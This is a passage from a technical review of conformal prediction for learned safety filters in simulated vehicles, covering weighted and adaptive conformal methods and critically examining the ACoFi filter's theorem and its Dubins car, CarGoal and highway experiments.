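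Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration states lie on open road and 10 near an obstacle, that every error near an obstacle is larger than every error on open road, and that $\alpha = 0.1$. Unweighted calibration sets the margin at the 91st smallest error, which is the smallest of the ten near obstacles. If the car later spends half its time near obstacles, this margin covers all the states on open road but only one in eleven of the rest, or about 55 percent overall. The likelihood ratios are 0.5/0.1 = 5 near an obstacle and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 on open road. When the errors are weighted by these ratios, the margin becomes the second largest error in the whole set, and coverage rises to 91 percent.

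The weighted margin depends mostly on ten errors, so both the margin and its coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 36 instead of 100.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to make some conditions more common and aimed for 90 percent coverage. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8 percent.

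That version used the true ratios, which an engineer rarely knows. The engineer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration states from states on the road. This requires only a log of the states the car has visited, with no rollouts. In the wing test, estimated ratios gave 91.0 percent coverage. But that problem had five input variables, and density ratios are much harder to estimate for camera images.

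If rain leads to larger errors at the same position and speed, it is not a covariate shift. It becomes one if the state includes the wetness of the road, but then the calibration data must include some wet roads, because reweighting cannot make up for a kind of state that the data lack.

### How much coverage a drift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do without both the likelihood ratio and the assumption of covariate shift. The engineer fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration error in advance, usually giving recent errors more weight. For any data at all, coverage is then at least

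$$1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Each $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the error sequence before and after swapping old error $i$ with the new error. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For exchangeable data every $d_i$ is zero, so fixed weights do not reduce coverage. For independent data, $d_i$ is at most twice this distance between the distributions of the old error and the new one.

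Suppose the weights are multiplied by $\rho < 1$ with each step into the past. If the distribution of independent errors moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the loss of coverage is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this is 2 percentage points. If the distribution instead changes suddenly, the loss $k$ steps later is at most $\rho^k$. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

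The engineer can run this method without knowing anything about the drift, but has to know the drift's size to compute the guarantee. Barber and colleagues leave open whether the engineer could tell from the data when the loss is large. The bound also holds for dependent data, such as consecutive moments of one drive, but the distances may then be so large that the bound rules out nothing.

In a simulation of gradual drift with a target of 90 percent coverage, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8 percent of cases, and a version that gives recent data more weight covered 88.8 percent. Also giving recent data more weight in fitting the prediction model raised coverage to 90.7 percent, with narrower intervals than the ordinary method's. On 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, the ordinary method covered 85.2 percent and the weighted one 89.0 percent. Shuffling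 the records raised the ordinary method's coverage to 89.9 percent, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

Forgetting old data rules out a finite margin at very small miscoverage rates. With $\rho = 0.99$, the unknown new error has at least 1 percent of the total weight, so the margin is infinite for any $\alpha$ below 0.01. The earlier calculation for a 600-step drive required $\alpha = 1/12{,}000$ at each step. A finite margin at that rate would require $1-\rho$ to be at most 1/12,000. To keep the drift bound from adding more than another 1/12,000 to the miss rate, $\varepsilon$ would then have to be below about one in 288 million.

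The filter itself can also cause drift, since changing the margin changes which states the car visits. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that coverage then changes by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions.

### Adaptive conformal inference

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) notes that if the data can change arbitrarily, only an infinite bound can guarantee coverage at the next step. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) therefore gives a weaker guarantee, which controls the share of misses over a long run. Its method, ACI, corrects itself after every step.

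At step $t$, ACI's bound is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of a list of past errors, meaning the value that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of them do not exceed. Once the new error is known, ACI sets $\text{miss}_t$ to 1 if the error exceeded the bound and to 0 otherwise, and updates the working rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

With a target of $\alpha = 0.2$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and widens the bound, while a success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01 and narrows it. One miss cancels four successes, so $\alpha_t$ stays level only if one step in five is a miss.

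The first step in the proof of the long-run miss rate is to show that $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the bound is infinite, so a miss is impossible and $\alpha_t$ rises. When $\alpha_t$ is above 1, the set of values that ACI allows is empty, so a miss is certain and $\alpha_t$ falls. Each update changes $\alpha_t$ by less than $\eta$, so it can't go below 0 or above 1 by more than $\eta$ before it turns back.

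Now add up the first $T$ updates. The intermediate values of $\alpha_t$ cancel, as in a telescoping sum, and leave

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \eta\, T\,(\alpha - m_T)$$

where $m_T$ is the share of steps that ACI missed. Since both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_{T+1}$ lie in a limited range, $m_T$ must be close to $\alpha$:

$$|m_T-\alpha| = \frac{|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|}{\eta\, T} \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{\eta\, T}$$

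For a drive of 600 steps that starts at $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, the right-hand side is 0.85/30, or about 0.028. The miss rate is therefore at most 0.228, which allows up to 137 misses. A direct count gives a slightly better limit of 124 misses for this starting point, because $\alpha_t$ cannot fall below −0.04 in ACI.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on daily stock volatility with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.005$, and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and showed four where a fixed $\alpha_t$ clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility during the 2008 financial crisis often fell outside the fixed method's intervals. ACI's coverage stayed near 90 percent, varying about as much as it would if each day had an independent 0.1 probability of a miss.

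They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with the counties ordered from east to west by time zone. The fixed method's coverage dropped where the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed near 90 percent.

In the stock test, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used raw errors instead, ACI's coverage swung much further from 90 percent, although the theorem guarantees the same long-run average coverage for both error measures.

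### What a long-run average permits

The proof doesn't require the past errors to be informative. Suppose ACI takes its bounds from a fixed list of old errors that are all zero, while every new error is positive. Every finite bound is then a miss. Once $\alpha_t$ has fallen to 0, a miss lowers it to −0.04. The bound is then infinite for four steps, which bring $\alpha_t$ back to 0, and the next step is another miss. The miss rate in this cycle is exactly 0.2, as intended. In a safety filter, the backup policy would be in control for four steps out of five, and on the fifth the task policy could act with no margin.

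Long quiet stretches are also dangerous because they allow ACI to miss many times in a row afterward. If ACI covers every error for 81 steps, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.2 to its maximum of 1.01 and the bound shrinks. If the errors then grow fast enough to exceed each new bound, ACI can miss 26 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and the bound becomes infinite. The runaway car in the earlier example takes only 21 steps to reach its final position inside the obstacle, so ACI could miss at every one of them and still meet its guarantee for the whole drive.

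A smaller step size lengthens the longest possible run of misses, which is 223 in a row with the settings from the stock experiment. A larger step size shortens it but makes the bound jump between very wide and very narrow. Gibbs and Candès analyze this trade-off in a model where the environment switches between hidden conditions. In that model, the step size that gives the tightest limit on the coverage error grows with the square root of the typical change from one step to the next. An engineer would have to know how fast conditions change to use this rule.

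### Repairs to ACI

Conformal PID control, the method of Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, borrows its three parts from the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed steady. The simplest part, quantile tracking, adjusts the bound itself instead of the working rate:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

The long-run guarantee still holds if the errors are bounded, even if the bound is unknown. The margin also stays finite, so a run of misses does not stop the car from pursuing its goal, but the margin may be too small for a while after the errors grow. With $\eta = 0.5$ meters and $\alpha = 0.2$, each miss adds 0.4 meters. If the margin is zero when the critic's error jumps to 8 meters, the margin takes 20 misses to reach 8 meters.

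The second part adds a correction that grows with the accumulated excess of misses and can become infinite, which extends the guarantee to unbounded errors. The third is a separate model that forecasts the next error, so the bound can widen before a miss. In a test on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, this model learned from forecasting errors in all 50 states. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official forecast's 80 percent intervals missed eight times, while those of conformal PID control missed three. When the errors follow no predictable pattern, the extra model only adds noise to the bound.

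The same paper compares ACI with quantile tracking on Amazon's stock price. At large step sizes, both methods kept coverage close to 90 percent, but ACI did so by frequently returning infinite intervals. Capping ACI's intervals at a finite size removes the long-run guarantee, so an engineer who capped an ACI margin to keep the car moving would lose that guarantee.

With PID control, the engineer must still choose how strongly each part reacts. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers, because a fast one can make the bound oscillate after a change and a slow one can leave it too narrow for a long time.

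Another repair shrinks the step size over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that a fixed step repeatedly produces empty or infinite sets, even when the data do not drift. With suitably shrinking steps, the bound converges to the correct value when the data do not drift and still meets a long-run guarantee when they do.

That guarantee is weaker, and the bound reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the step size for quantile tracking is $t^{-0.6}$ meters and errors range from 0 to 10 meters. By step 600, the step size is about 2 centimeters, so widening the margin by 2 meters takes more than a hundred misses in a row. The theorem puts the miss rate over those 600 steps within 0.85 of its target, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ it allows any miss rate from 0 to 1.

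Other repairs aim for good coverage in every window of time. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that quantile tracking already has a guarantee for every window, with an allowance that shrinks as the window grows. The telescoping argument gives ACI a guarantee of the same kind. At $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the miss rate in any window of $W$ steps is within $21/W$ of 0.2. The allowance is 0.035 for 600 steps but 0.81 for 26 steps, so the guarantee allows a 26-step window in which every step is a miss.

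Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the step size as data arrive in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) developed a method whose results hold for windows of every length at once. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes these results as a coverage guarantee. But Gui, Barber and Ma caution in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) that the results limit regret, meaning how much worse the bounds score than the best alternative in hindsight, and that low regret alone does not ensure coverage.

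Gui and colleagues also show that strictly controlling the long-run miss rate makes the margin less accurate. Each new error exceeds a perfect margin with probability exactly 0.2, so the number of misses varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 10 over 600 steps and 98 over 60,000. In the example above, ACI must keep its count within 17 of the target however long it runs, so it has to depart repeatedly from the perfect margin.

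Some methods guarantee a miss rate within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of $\alpha$ after $T$ steps on every possible data sequence. On independent data with a fixed distribution, such a method will sometimes disagree with a perfect margin about whether there was a miss. The lowest achievable number of disagreements grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for $\beta$ up to 1/2, the same rate as for split conformal prediction, and like $T^\beta$ for larger $\beta$. ACI with a fixed step has $\beta = 1$, so on such data it disagrees with the perfect margin on a constant share of steps, however long it runs.

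Their own method achieves the best rate. It uses split conformal prediction until one more miss would exceed the limit on misses, and then makes the bound infinite. If one more success would exceed the limit on successes, it returns an empty set to force a miss. Forced misses make no sense in a safety filter, and an engineer can largely avoid them by loosening the limit on successes. The looser of the two limits determines the rate, so a strict cap on excess misses alone does not worsen the rate. But the cap can also bring a useless margin's miss rate down to the target by making the bound infinite often enough.

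### When the true error stays hidden

All of these updates depend on knowing whether the last bound held. Gibbs and Candès restrict their method to cases where the true answer appears after every step, as it does for stock prices. For a safety critic, the true answer is what the backup policy would achieve from the current state, which remains unknown if the task policy stays in control.

An engineer can keep ACI running by substituting a quantity the car observes. Huriot and colleagues use the critic's own one-step target. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the gap between the internal state that a learned model predicted and the one it infers from the next observation. The guarantee then applies only to the substitute, so, as with split conformal prediction on TD residuals, the recorded miss rate can stay near its intended level while the critic's real error exceeds the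 margin at every step.

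## A safety filter that sets its margin from its own TD residuals

Huriot and colleagues' Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) feeds the critic's TD residuals into ACI and uses the resulting bound as the safety margin. The car can compute each residual one step later, so ACoFi needs neither rollouts nor a separate calibration set. ACoFi is therefore the most direct test of whether a critic's own error estimates can set its margin.

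### One step of the algorithm

After each step, ACoFi computes the critic's target $R_t$, which is the part in square brackets in the formula for the TD residual. The error measure counts only overestimates of safety:

$$S_t = \max\{\,Q_\theta(y_t,u_t) - R_t,\ 0\,\}$$

If $S_t$ exceeds the current margin $q_t$, the step is a miss. ACoFi then updates the working rate $\alpha_t$ as in ACI, adds $S_t$ to a list of all the errors so far, and takes the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of the list as the next margin. The task policy may choose the next action $u$ if

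$$Q_\theta(y_{t+1},u) \ \ge\ q_{t+1} + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,l(y_{t+1})$$

Otherwise the backup policy acts. Discounting mixes a little of the present gap into every score, so even a bad action gets a somewhat higher score when the car is far from the obstacle. The last term cancels that increase.

In the earlier example of a TD residual, the gap was 12 meters, the critic scored the action at 4.0 and the target was 3.18, so $S_t$ is 0.82. If the margin was 0.5, the error exceeds it and counts as a miss. Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and a step size of 0.05 for a simulated car. With those settings, the miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.20 to 0.16. If the list now holds 99 errors, the new margin is the 84th smallest, say 0.6. With a gap of 11 meters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the next action needs a score of at least 0.6 + 0.098 + 0.22, or about 0.92.

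The margin is infinite when the list is too short for the required quantile, so at these settings the backup policy acts on the second, third and fourth steps of a run even if the first steps have no misses.

### What the theorem bounds

A step without a miss implies a lower limit on $V_\theta(y_{t+1})$, the critic's highest score for any action in the next state:

$$B_t = \frac{Q_\theta(y_t,u_t) - q_t - (1-\gamma)\,l(y_t)}{\gamma}$$

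The theorem states that, with probability one, this limit holds on nearly the intended share of steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[V_\theta(y_{t+1}) \ge B_t\big] \ \ge\ 1-\alpha + O\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $O(1/T)$ is a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The minimum in the target is never larger than $V_\theta(y_{t+1})$, so whenever the next score falls below $B_t$, the step is also a miss. ACI limits the misses, so it limits these cases too.

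Every quantity in the theorem except the distance $l$ comes from the critic. The theorem limits how often the critic's score at the next state falls below a bound derived from its score at the present one, not how often the car fails. A car whose critic has the constant 5-meter offset described earlier could crash on every drive while its miss rate stayed below $\alpha$. A miss also doesn't have to involve danger. In the example above, $B_t$ is 3.33 and the next state's score is 3.0, so the bound failed in a state that the critic scored as comfortably safe.

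Huriot and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe the guarantee as soft rather than hard, and they assume only that the backup policy is the safest one available, not that it is safe. To connect the guarantee to real safety, they assume that errors observed in the critic's values correlate with changes in true safety. If so, the filter becomes more cautious when the car is in more danger.

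The assumption is plausible for errors caused by unexpected motion. Suppose the car moves at twice the expected speed for one step and ends up closer to the obstacle than the critic predicted. The new state then gets a lower score, and the residual rises in response to real danger. But the new score still assumes normal speed from then on, so the residual reflects only one step of disturbance, although getting around an obstacle takes many steps. Huriot and colleagues leave multi-step prediction to future work. The assumption is much weaker for errors that neighboring states share, because these largely cancel in the residual.

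They also point out that a negative score does not necessarily mean a crash is inevitable, because the critic is only an approximation and the same camera image can come from different real situations. Both points are correct, but they apply equally to positive scores, so a car that keeps its score above zero may still crash.

### Misses on the task policy's own steps

The filter lets the task policy act only when $B_t$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so any task-policy step that leads to a state with a score below $\varepsilon$ is a miss. Since misses make up at most about a fraction $\alpha$ of all steps, the number of these task-policy steps is also at most about $\alpha$ times the total number of steps.

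Huriot and colleagues then conclude that, in the long run, the score stays at or above $\varepsilon$ on at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the steps that use the task policy. This does not follow, because the misses may not be spread evenly over the two policies. When the margin is infinite, the backup policy acts and a miss is impossible. These steps lower the overall miss rate, which allows more misses on the task policy's steps.

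The difference is large when the backup policy acts often. In CarGoal, the second of the two experiments, runs lasted 1,000 steps, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ the backup policy acted on about 424 of them. The theorem allows about 200 misses in total. If all of those misses fell on the 576 steps where the task policy acted, its miss rate would be 35 percent instead of 20 percent. The same calculation gives 19 percent for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 89 percent for $\alpha = 0.5$.

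The results were far better than this limit. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the critic scored an average of 36 states per run as unsafe. Even if the task policy caused all of them, they would make up only about 6 percent of its steps. The corollary's stronger claim was therefore true in this experiment, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Credit from quiet driving

When $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, the original ACI by Gibbs and Candès forces a miss, whereas ACoFi sets the margin to zero. In ACoFi, a step without an overestimate therefore still counts as a success, and the pseudo-code puts no upper limit on $\alpha_t$. Huriot and colleagues take a value above 1 as a sign that the critic is currently accurate and that the filter can therefore be less cautious.

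The upper limit on misses still holds, because an infinite margin still stops misses when $\alpha_t$ gets close to zero. But $\alpha_t$ can now keep rising during quiet driving. Suppose the car drives 400 steps on which the critic never overestimates its target. Each step adds 0.01, so $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.2 to 4.2. The car then enters an area where the critic overestimates at every step. Each miss subtracts 0.04, so the margin stays at zero for 80 misses in a row while $\alpha_t$ falls back to 1.

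The margin then stays at zero for a while longer, because the list of past errors holds 400 zeros from the quiet stretch and its lower quantiles are therefore zero. Under the quantile rule, the margin first becomes positive after 100 misses in a row, when the car has driven 500 steps and missed on exactly 20 percent of them, as the theorem allows. In the simulated-car experiment, a trip to the goal took about 120 steps, so the filter could have no margin for most of a trip. Only the fixed part of the threshold, $\gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,l$, would remain.

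Credit keeps accumulating only if the critic overestimates, giving a positive residual, on fewer than a share $\alpha$ of the steps. A critic with random errors around zero overestimates on about half of all steps, which is enough to prevent the buildup at $\alpha = 0.2$, but a slightly pessimistic critic might not overestimate often enough. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the highest rate in the experiments, a critic that overestimates on just under half of the steps would build up credit. Huriot and colleagues plot part of one run with disturbed speed and steering. The margin there is sometimes infinite, so $\alpha_t$ must have been close to zero then. They do not report how $\alpha_t$ changed in the other runs. They suggest carrying the adaptation over between tasks with the same source of uncertainty, which would also carry over any accumulated credit.

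Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ACI acts as an integrator, which adds up past coverage errors. Control engineers call this kind of buildup integrator windup and usually prevent it by limiting the sum. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a similar fix in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, setting a slightly negative margin whenever the working rate exceeds 1. Their errors, like ACoFi's, are never negative, so every step with a negative margin is a miss. The same rule would keep ACoFi's $\alpha_t$ at or below 1.01, and in the example above the margin would become positive after at most 24 misses instead of 100.

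### The Dubins car

The first experiment uses a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The critic receives features that a world model (a network trained to predict the next observation) extracts from an overhead image. The task policy steers toward a goal and ignores the two obstacles on the way. A run ends when the car has reached the goal five times or after 1,000 steps.

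Huriot and colleagues compared the task policy alone, a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.1, and ACoFi over 16 runs in each of four conditions. In the first condition, the car moved as it had in training. In the other three, random disturbances at every step changed its speed by up to 100 percent, its turning rate by up to the size of a full steering command, or both. A step counts as unsafe if the critic's score for the state is 0.1 or lower. The table gives averages per run, and a run took about 600 steps.

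| Condition | Unsafe steps: task policy alone | Unsafe steps: fixed threshold | Unsafe steps: ACoFi | Backup steps: fixed threshold | Backup steps: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in all four conditions, and every car reached its goal five times. With disturbed steering, ACoFi avoided about 3 of the 4.8 unsafe steps. With both disturbances at once, it avoided only 1 of 3.4, the smallest reduction of the four. The abstract describes the advantage as especially large under unfamiliar conditions, which fits the first of these results but not the second. Huriot and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so it is hard to tell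 how much of this pattern is chance.

The theorem does little to explain these numbers. It guarantees that, in the long run, task actions lead to a score below 0.1 on at most 20 percent of steps. Without a filter, the task policy had unsafe scores on only 2.5 to 3.3 percent of steps, so a filter that never intervened would have met the guarantee in all four conditions.

ACoFi also intervened more often than the fixed filter, and more than twice as often under training conditions. Raising the fixed threshold would also have increased interventions, but Huriot and colleagues do not report results for a fixed filter that intervened as often as ACoFi.

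The two filters also differ in a way that has nothing to do with adaptation. Suppose the car is 5 meters from an obstacle and the task policy's action leads to a state with a score of 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the target is

$$0.02 \times 5 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.149$$

A critic with no TD residual gives the action this score. The fixed filter allows the action because it requires only 0.1, but the next state counts as unsafe because 0.05 is below 0.1. ACoFi blocks the action because its threshold is 0.098 + 0.1 = 0.198 even when its margin is zero. The fixed filter therefore allows some steps that the experiment defines as unsafe, even when the critic has no residual to adapt to.

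This may account for much of the result under training conditions. The lowest score in a run averaged 0.040 with the fixed filter, which is above zero but too low to count as safe. With ACoFi it averaged 0.194. Running ACoFi with its margin held at zero would have shown how much the adaptation adds, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### CarGoal

The second, harder experiment uses CarGoal, a task from Safety-Gymnasium, which is a set of simulated environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. A car with two separately driven front wheels has to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones or bumping into movable cubes, and the filter has to judge safety from camera images. The critic learned from 2,000 runs of the task policy. The filter leads the car into states that differ from those in the training runs, and Huriot and colleagues report that the critic was wrong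 about some of them.

Each controller ran 25 times for 1,000 steps, with a fixed threshold of 0.01 for comparison. In the table of results, a step is unsafe if the critic scores the state below zero. All figures are averages per run.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
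| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

These results are the best evidence for ACoFi, because here it did better without intervening more often. At $\alpha = 0.4$, it handed over to the backup policy less often than the fixed filter, had less than a third as many unsafe steps and reached slightly more goals. It must have intervened at better moments, at least by the critic's scores. Each reduction in $\alpha$ also reduced the number of unsafe steps, so $\alpha$ gives an engineer some control over how cautious the filter is.

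The task policy alone reached 5.92 goals per run, and every filter from both methods reduced that by 78 to 86 percent. Huriot and colleagues report a loss of at most 30 percent for ACoFi, but they measure it against the fixed filter rather than the task policy alone. The filters differed too little to rank them by goals reached. Their totals over all 25 runs ranged from 20 to 33 goals, with no consistent trend as $\alpha$ fell.

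No setting kept the critic's score above zero throughout, either. The lowest score in a run averaged −0.107 with the fixed filter and between −0.090 and −0.060 with ACoFi. In a typical run, the car still passed through states where, according to the critic, failure was unavoidable.

### Whether the cars crashed

Both experiments use the same critic to control the filter and to classify steps as unsafe. This favors any filter whose interventions are well timed according to that critic's scores. The backup policy always picks the action the critic scores highest, so handing control to it tends to raise the scores whether or not the car is safer. If the critic overestimates safety in part of the arena, the backup policy may steer the car toward it, and this would count as an improvement.

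The paper is not entirely consistent about what counts as a violation. One figure caption describes a violation in the Dubins task as the center of the car being inside an obstacle, but the definition of the measure and the caption of the CarGoal table both refer to the critic's value. Neither the results nor the appendices report how often a car hit an obstacle. The paper mentions collisions only with the outer walls of the Dubins arena, and none occurred, even with the task policy alone.

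Safety violations would have been easy to count directly. ACoFi uses the distance $l(y_t)$ at every step, and Huriot and colleagues defined it in both tasks as the simulator's true distance to the nearest obstacle, so they only had to count the steps on which it was negative. In CarGoal, the simulator also computes costs for entering hazard zones and for touching or moving the cubes, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, and the example code in the documentation returns a cost after every step.

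Two of the three ACoFi researchers had already counted real violations in the same two environments. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared learned filters that processed images in different ways, each with a fixed threshold. They ran each filter 50 times and used the simulator to count the states in which the car was in an obstacle or hazard.

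In CarGoal, the task policy alone had 61.06 violations per run. The 13 filters that relied only on the critic's score had between 19.40 and 73.42, and one of them had more violations than the task policy alone. In the Dubins task, the figure was 8.18 without a filter and between 0.60 and 9.80 with one, and four of the 13 filters were worse than no filter. When the critic's training left features from DINO, the image model behind ACoFi's world model, unchanged, one form of the features gave 4.96 violations and another gave 9.80. The critics and test runs differ from those in the ACoFi experiments, so these numbers don't measure how often ACoFi's cars crashed. They do show that a critic of this type can make a car less safe, and the critic's own scores might not reveal it.

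ACI can link misses to failures, although it does not do so in this filter. Wu and colleagues also use an adaptive margin, but they compare the prediction with a measured quantity, the value of the safety constraint at the next step. Their controller picks only actions whose predicted value is at least as large as the margin. If the constraint is then violated, the prediction was wrong by more than the margin, so the step is a miss. A limit on misses is therefore also a limit on violations. This works only while some action passes the test, and looking one step ahead does not ensure that, because a car that is still clear of the obstacle may already be moving too fast to stop.

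Wu and colleagues also criticize standard ACI for reacting equally to a near miss and a catastrophe. The criticism applies to ACoFi, where an overestimate that exceeds the margin by one centimeter lowers $\alpha_t$ as much as one that exceeds it by ten meters. In Wu and colleagues' method, a miss that comes with a real violation lowers the working rate further, in proportion to the violation's severity.

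*Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) shows that a filter's miss rate can be far higher than its failure rate. Hu's filter controls a simulated quadrotor among moving obstacles and adapts a bound on their acceleration. It accepts a flight plan only if the plan avoids every position the obstacles could reach within that bound. In four scenes with obstacles that never give way, at least one obstacle exceeded its acceleration bound in 17.02 percent of the accepted plans. The rate was 0.093 percent on the steps the quadrotor flew, because the filter replaced its plan after 1.7 steps on average, so the quadrotor seldom flew the later parts. There were no collisions with the filter, compared with 137 without one.

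Hu's miss rate for plans was thus about 180 times the rate for executed steps, and we can infer little from it alone about how often the quadrotor would crash. But Hu's misses are measured against where the obstacles actually went, so if the filter's other assumptions hold, a collision can't happen without a miss. ACoFi's misses are measured against the critic's next score, and a car can hit an obstacle without any miss occurring first.

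## Margins calibrated against what happened: rollouts on a highway task

ACoFi compares the critic with itself, so its margin can stay small while the car is in danger. An engineer can instead let the backup policy drive and compare the critic's score with the result. Tabbara and colleagues calibrated margins this way for a simulated car overtaking on a highway and judged the finished filters by counting crashes.

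The margin $q$ comes from the split conformal procedure described earlier, with one rollout from a random moment of each calibration drive. If $V_\theta(y)$ is the critic's score for state $y$, then $V_\theta(y) - q$ is a lower bound on what the backup policy would achieve from $y$. The filter computes the state $y'$ that the task policy's action would lead to, and allows the action if the bound is positive at $y'$. Unlike in ACoFi, a miss means that the backup policy actually did worse than the critic predicted, by more than the margin.

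### Five critics on the highway

The state consists of ten numbers giving the positions and speeds of three cars and the heading of the controlled car. The controlled car has to pass a car ahead without hitting an oncoming car or leaving the road. Its task policy drives up the middle of the road at a steady speed and ignores the other two cars, which never change speed. A drive succeeds if the car reaches the end of the road within 200 steps without a violation (a collision or leaving the road).

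Tabbara and colleagues trained five critics, each with its own backup policy, changing only the random seed for the initial network weights. They used 10,000 calibration states and rollouts of up to 200 steps. At $\alpha = 0.06$, the margin is the 9,401st smallest error. Scores are ten times the distance to the nearest danger, and the road is 2 units wide, so no state has a true value above 10. The largest margin, 2.37, corresponds to a distance of about an eighth of the road's width.

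They then ran each filter for 50 drives:

| Controller | Margin | Drives with a violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 1 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 2 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 3 | 6% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 4 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 11 | 22% |
| Task policy alone | none | 23 | 46% |

Every drive without a violation also reached the end of the road in time, so these margins did not stop the car from completing the task.

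Each of the five critics with a larger measured error also had more violations, so ranking them by error or by violations gave the same order. If the two were unrelated, the rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. Measuring error on the rollouts therefore made it possible to identify which critic to distrust before any of these test drives.

The order of the best four critics is much less certain, because adjacent critics in the table differ by a single drive. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true violation rate is 0.05 to 10.6 percent for critic 3 and 2.2 to 19.2 percent for critic 1. Critic 2's interval, 11.5 to 36.0 percent, does not overlap with critic 3's.

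### Why the largest margin did not rescue the worst critic

A margin is supposed to compensate for the critic's errors, but here it did not do so fully. Critic 2 had the largest margin and still had 11 times as many violations as critic 3. If margins fully compensated for errors, a bad critic with a large margin would be about as safe as a good critic with a small one, though more cautious.

Random error in the calibration can't explain this. The true coverage of a margin calibrated on 10,000 exchangeable states will rarely differ from 94 percent by more than half a percentage point. But 94 percent coverage allows an average of 12 misses in a 200-step drive, and one miss at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

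Violations also did not fall steadily when Tabbara and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to make the filters more cautious. They attribute this to the small number of drives and a change in the states where the backup policy takes over. During training, the backup policy took over only when the critic's score for the next state had dropped to zero, so it learned mostly from states where the task policy was about to get into trouble. A filter with a large margin hands over much earlier, when the other cars and the road's edges are still far away. The backup policy had little training in such states and may steer badly. Tabbara and colleagues think this affected all five critics, and critic 2 most.

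This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The table doesn't show whether it is correct, because critic 2 differs from the others in both quality and margin. Critic 2 was also clearly the worst at other values of $\alpha$, which suggests that its margin at 0.06 was not the only problem.

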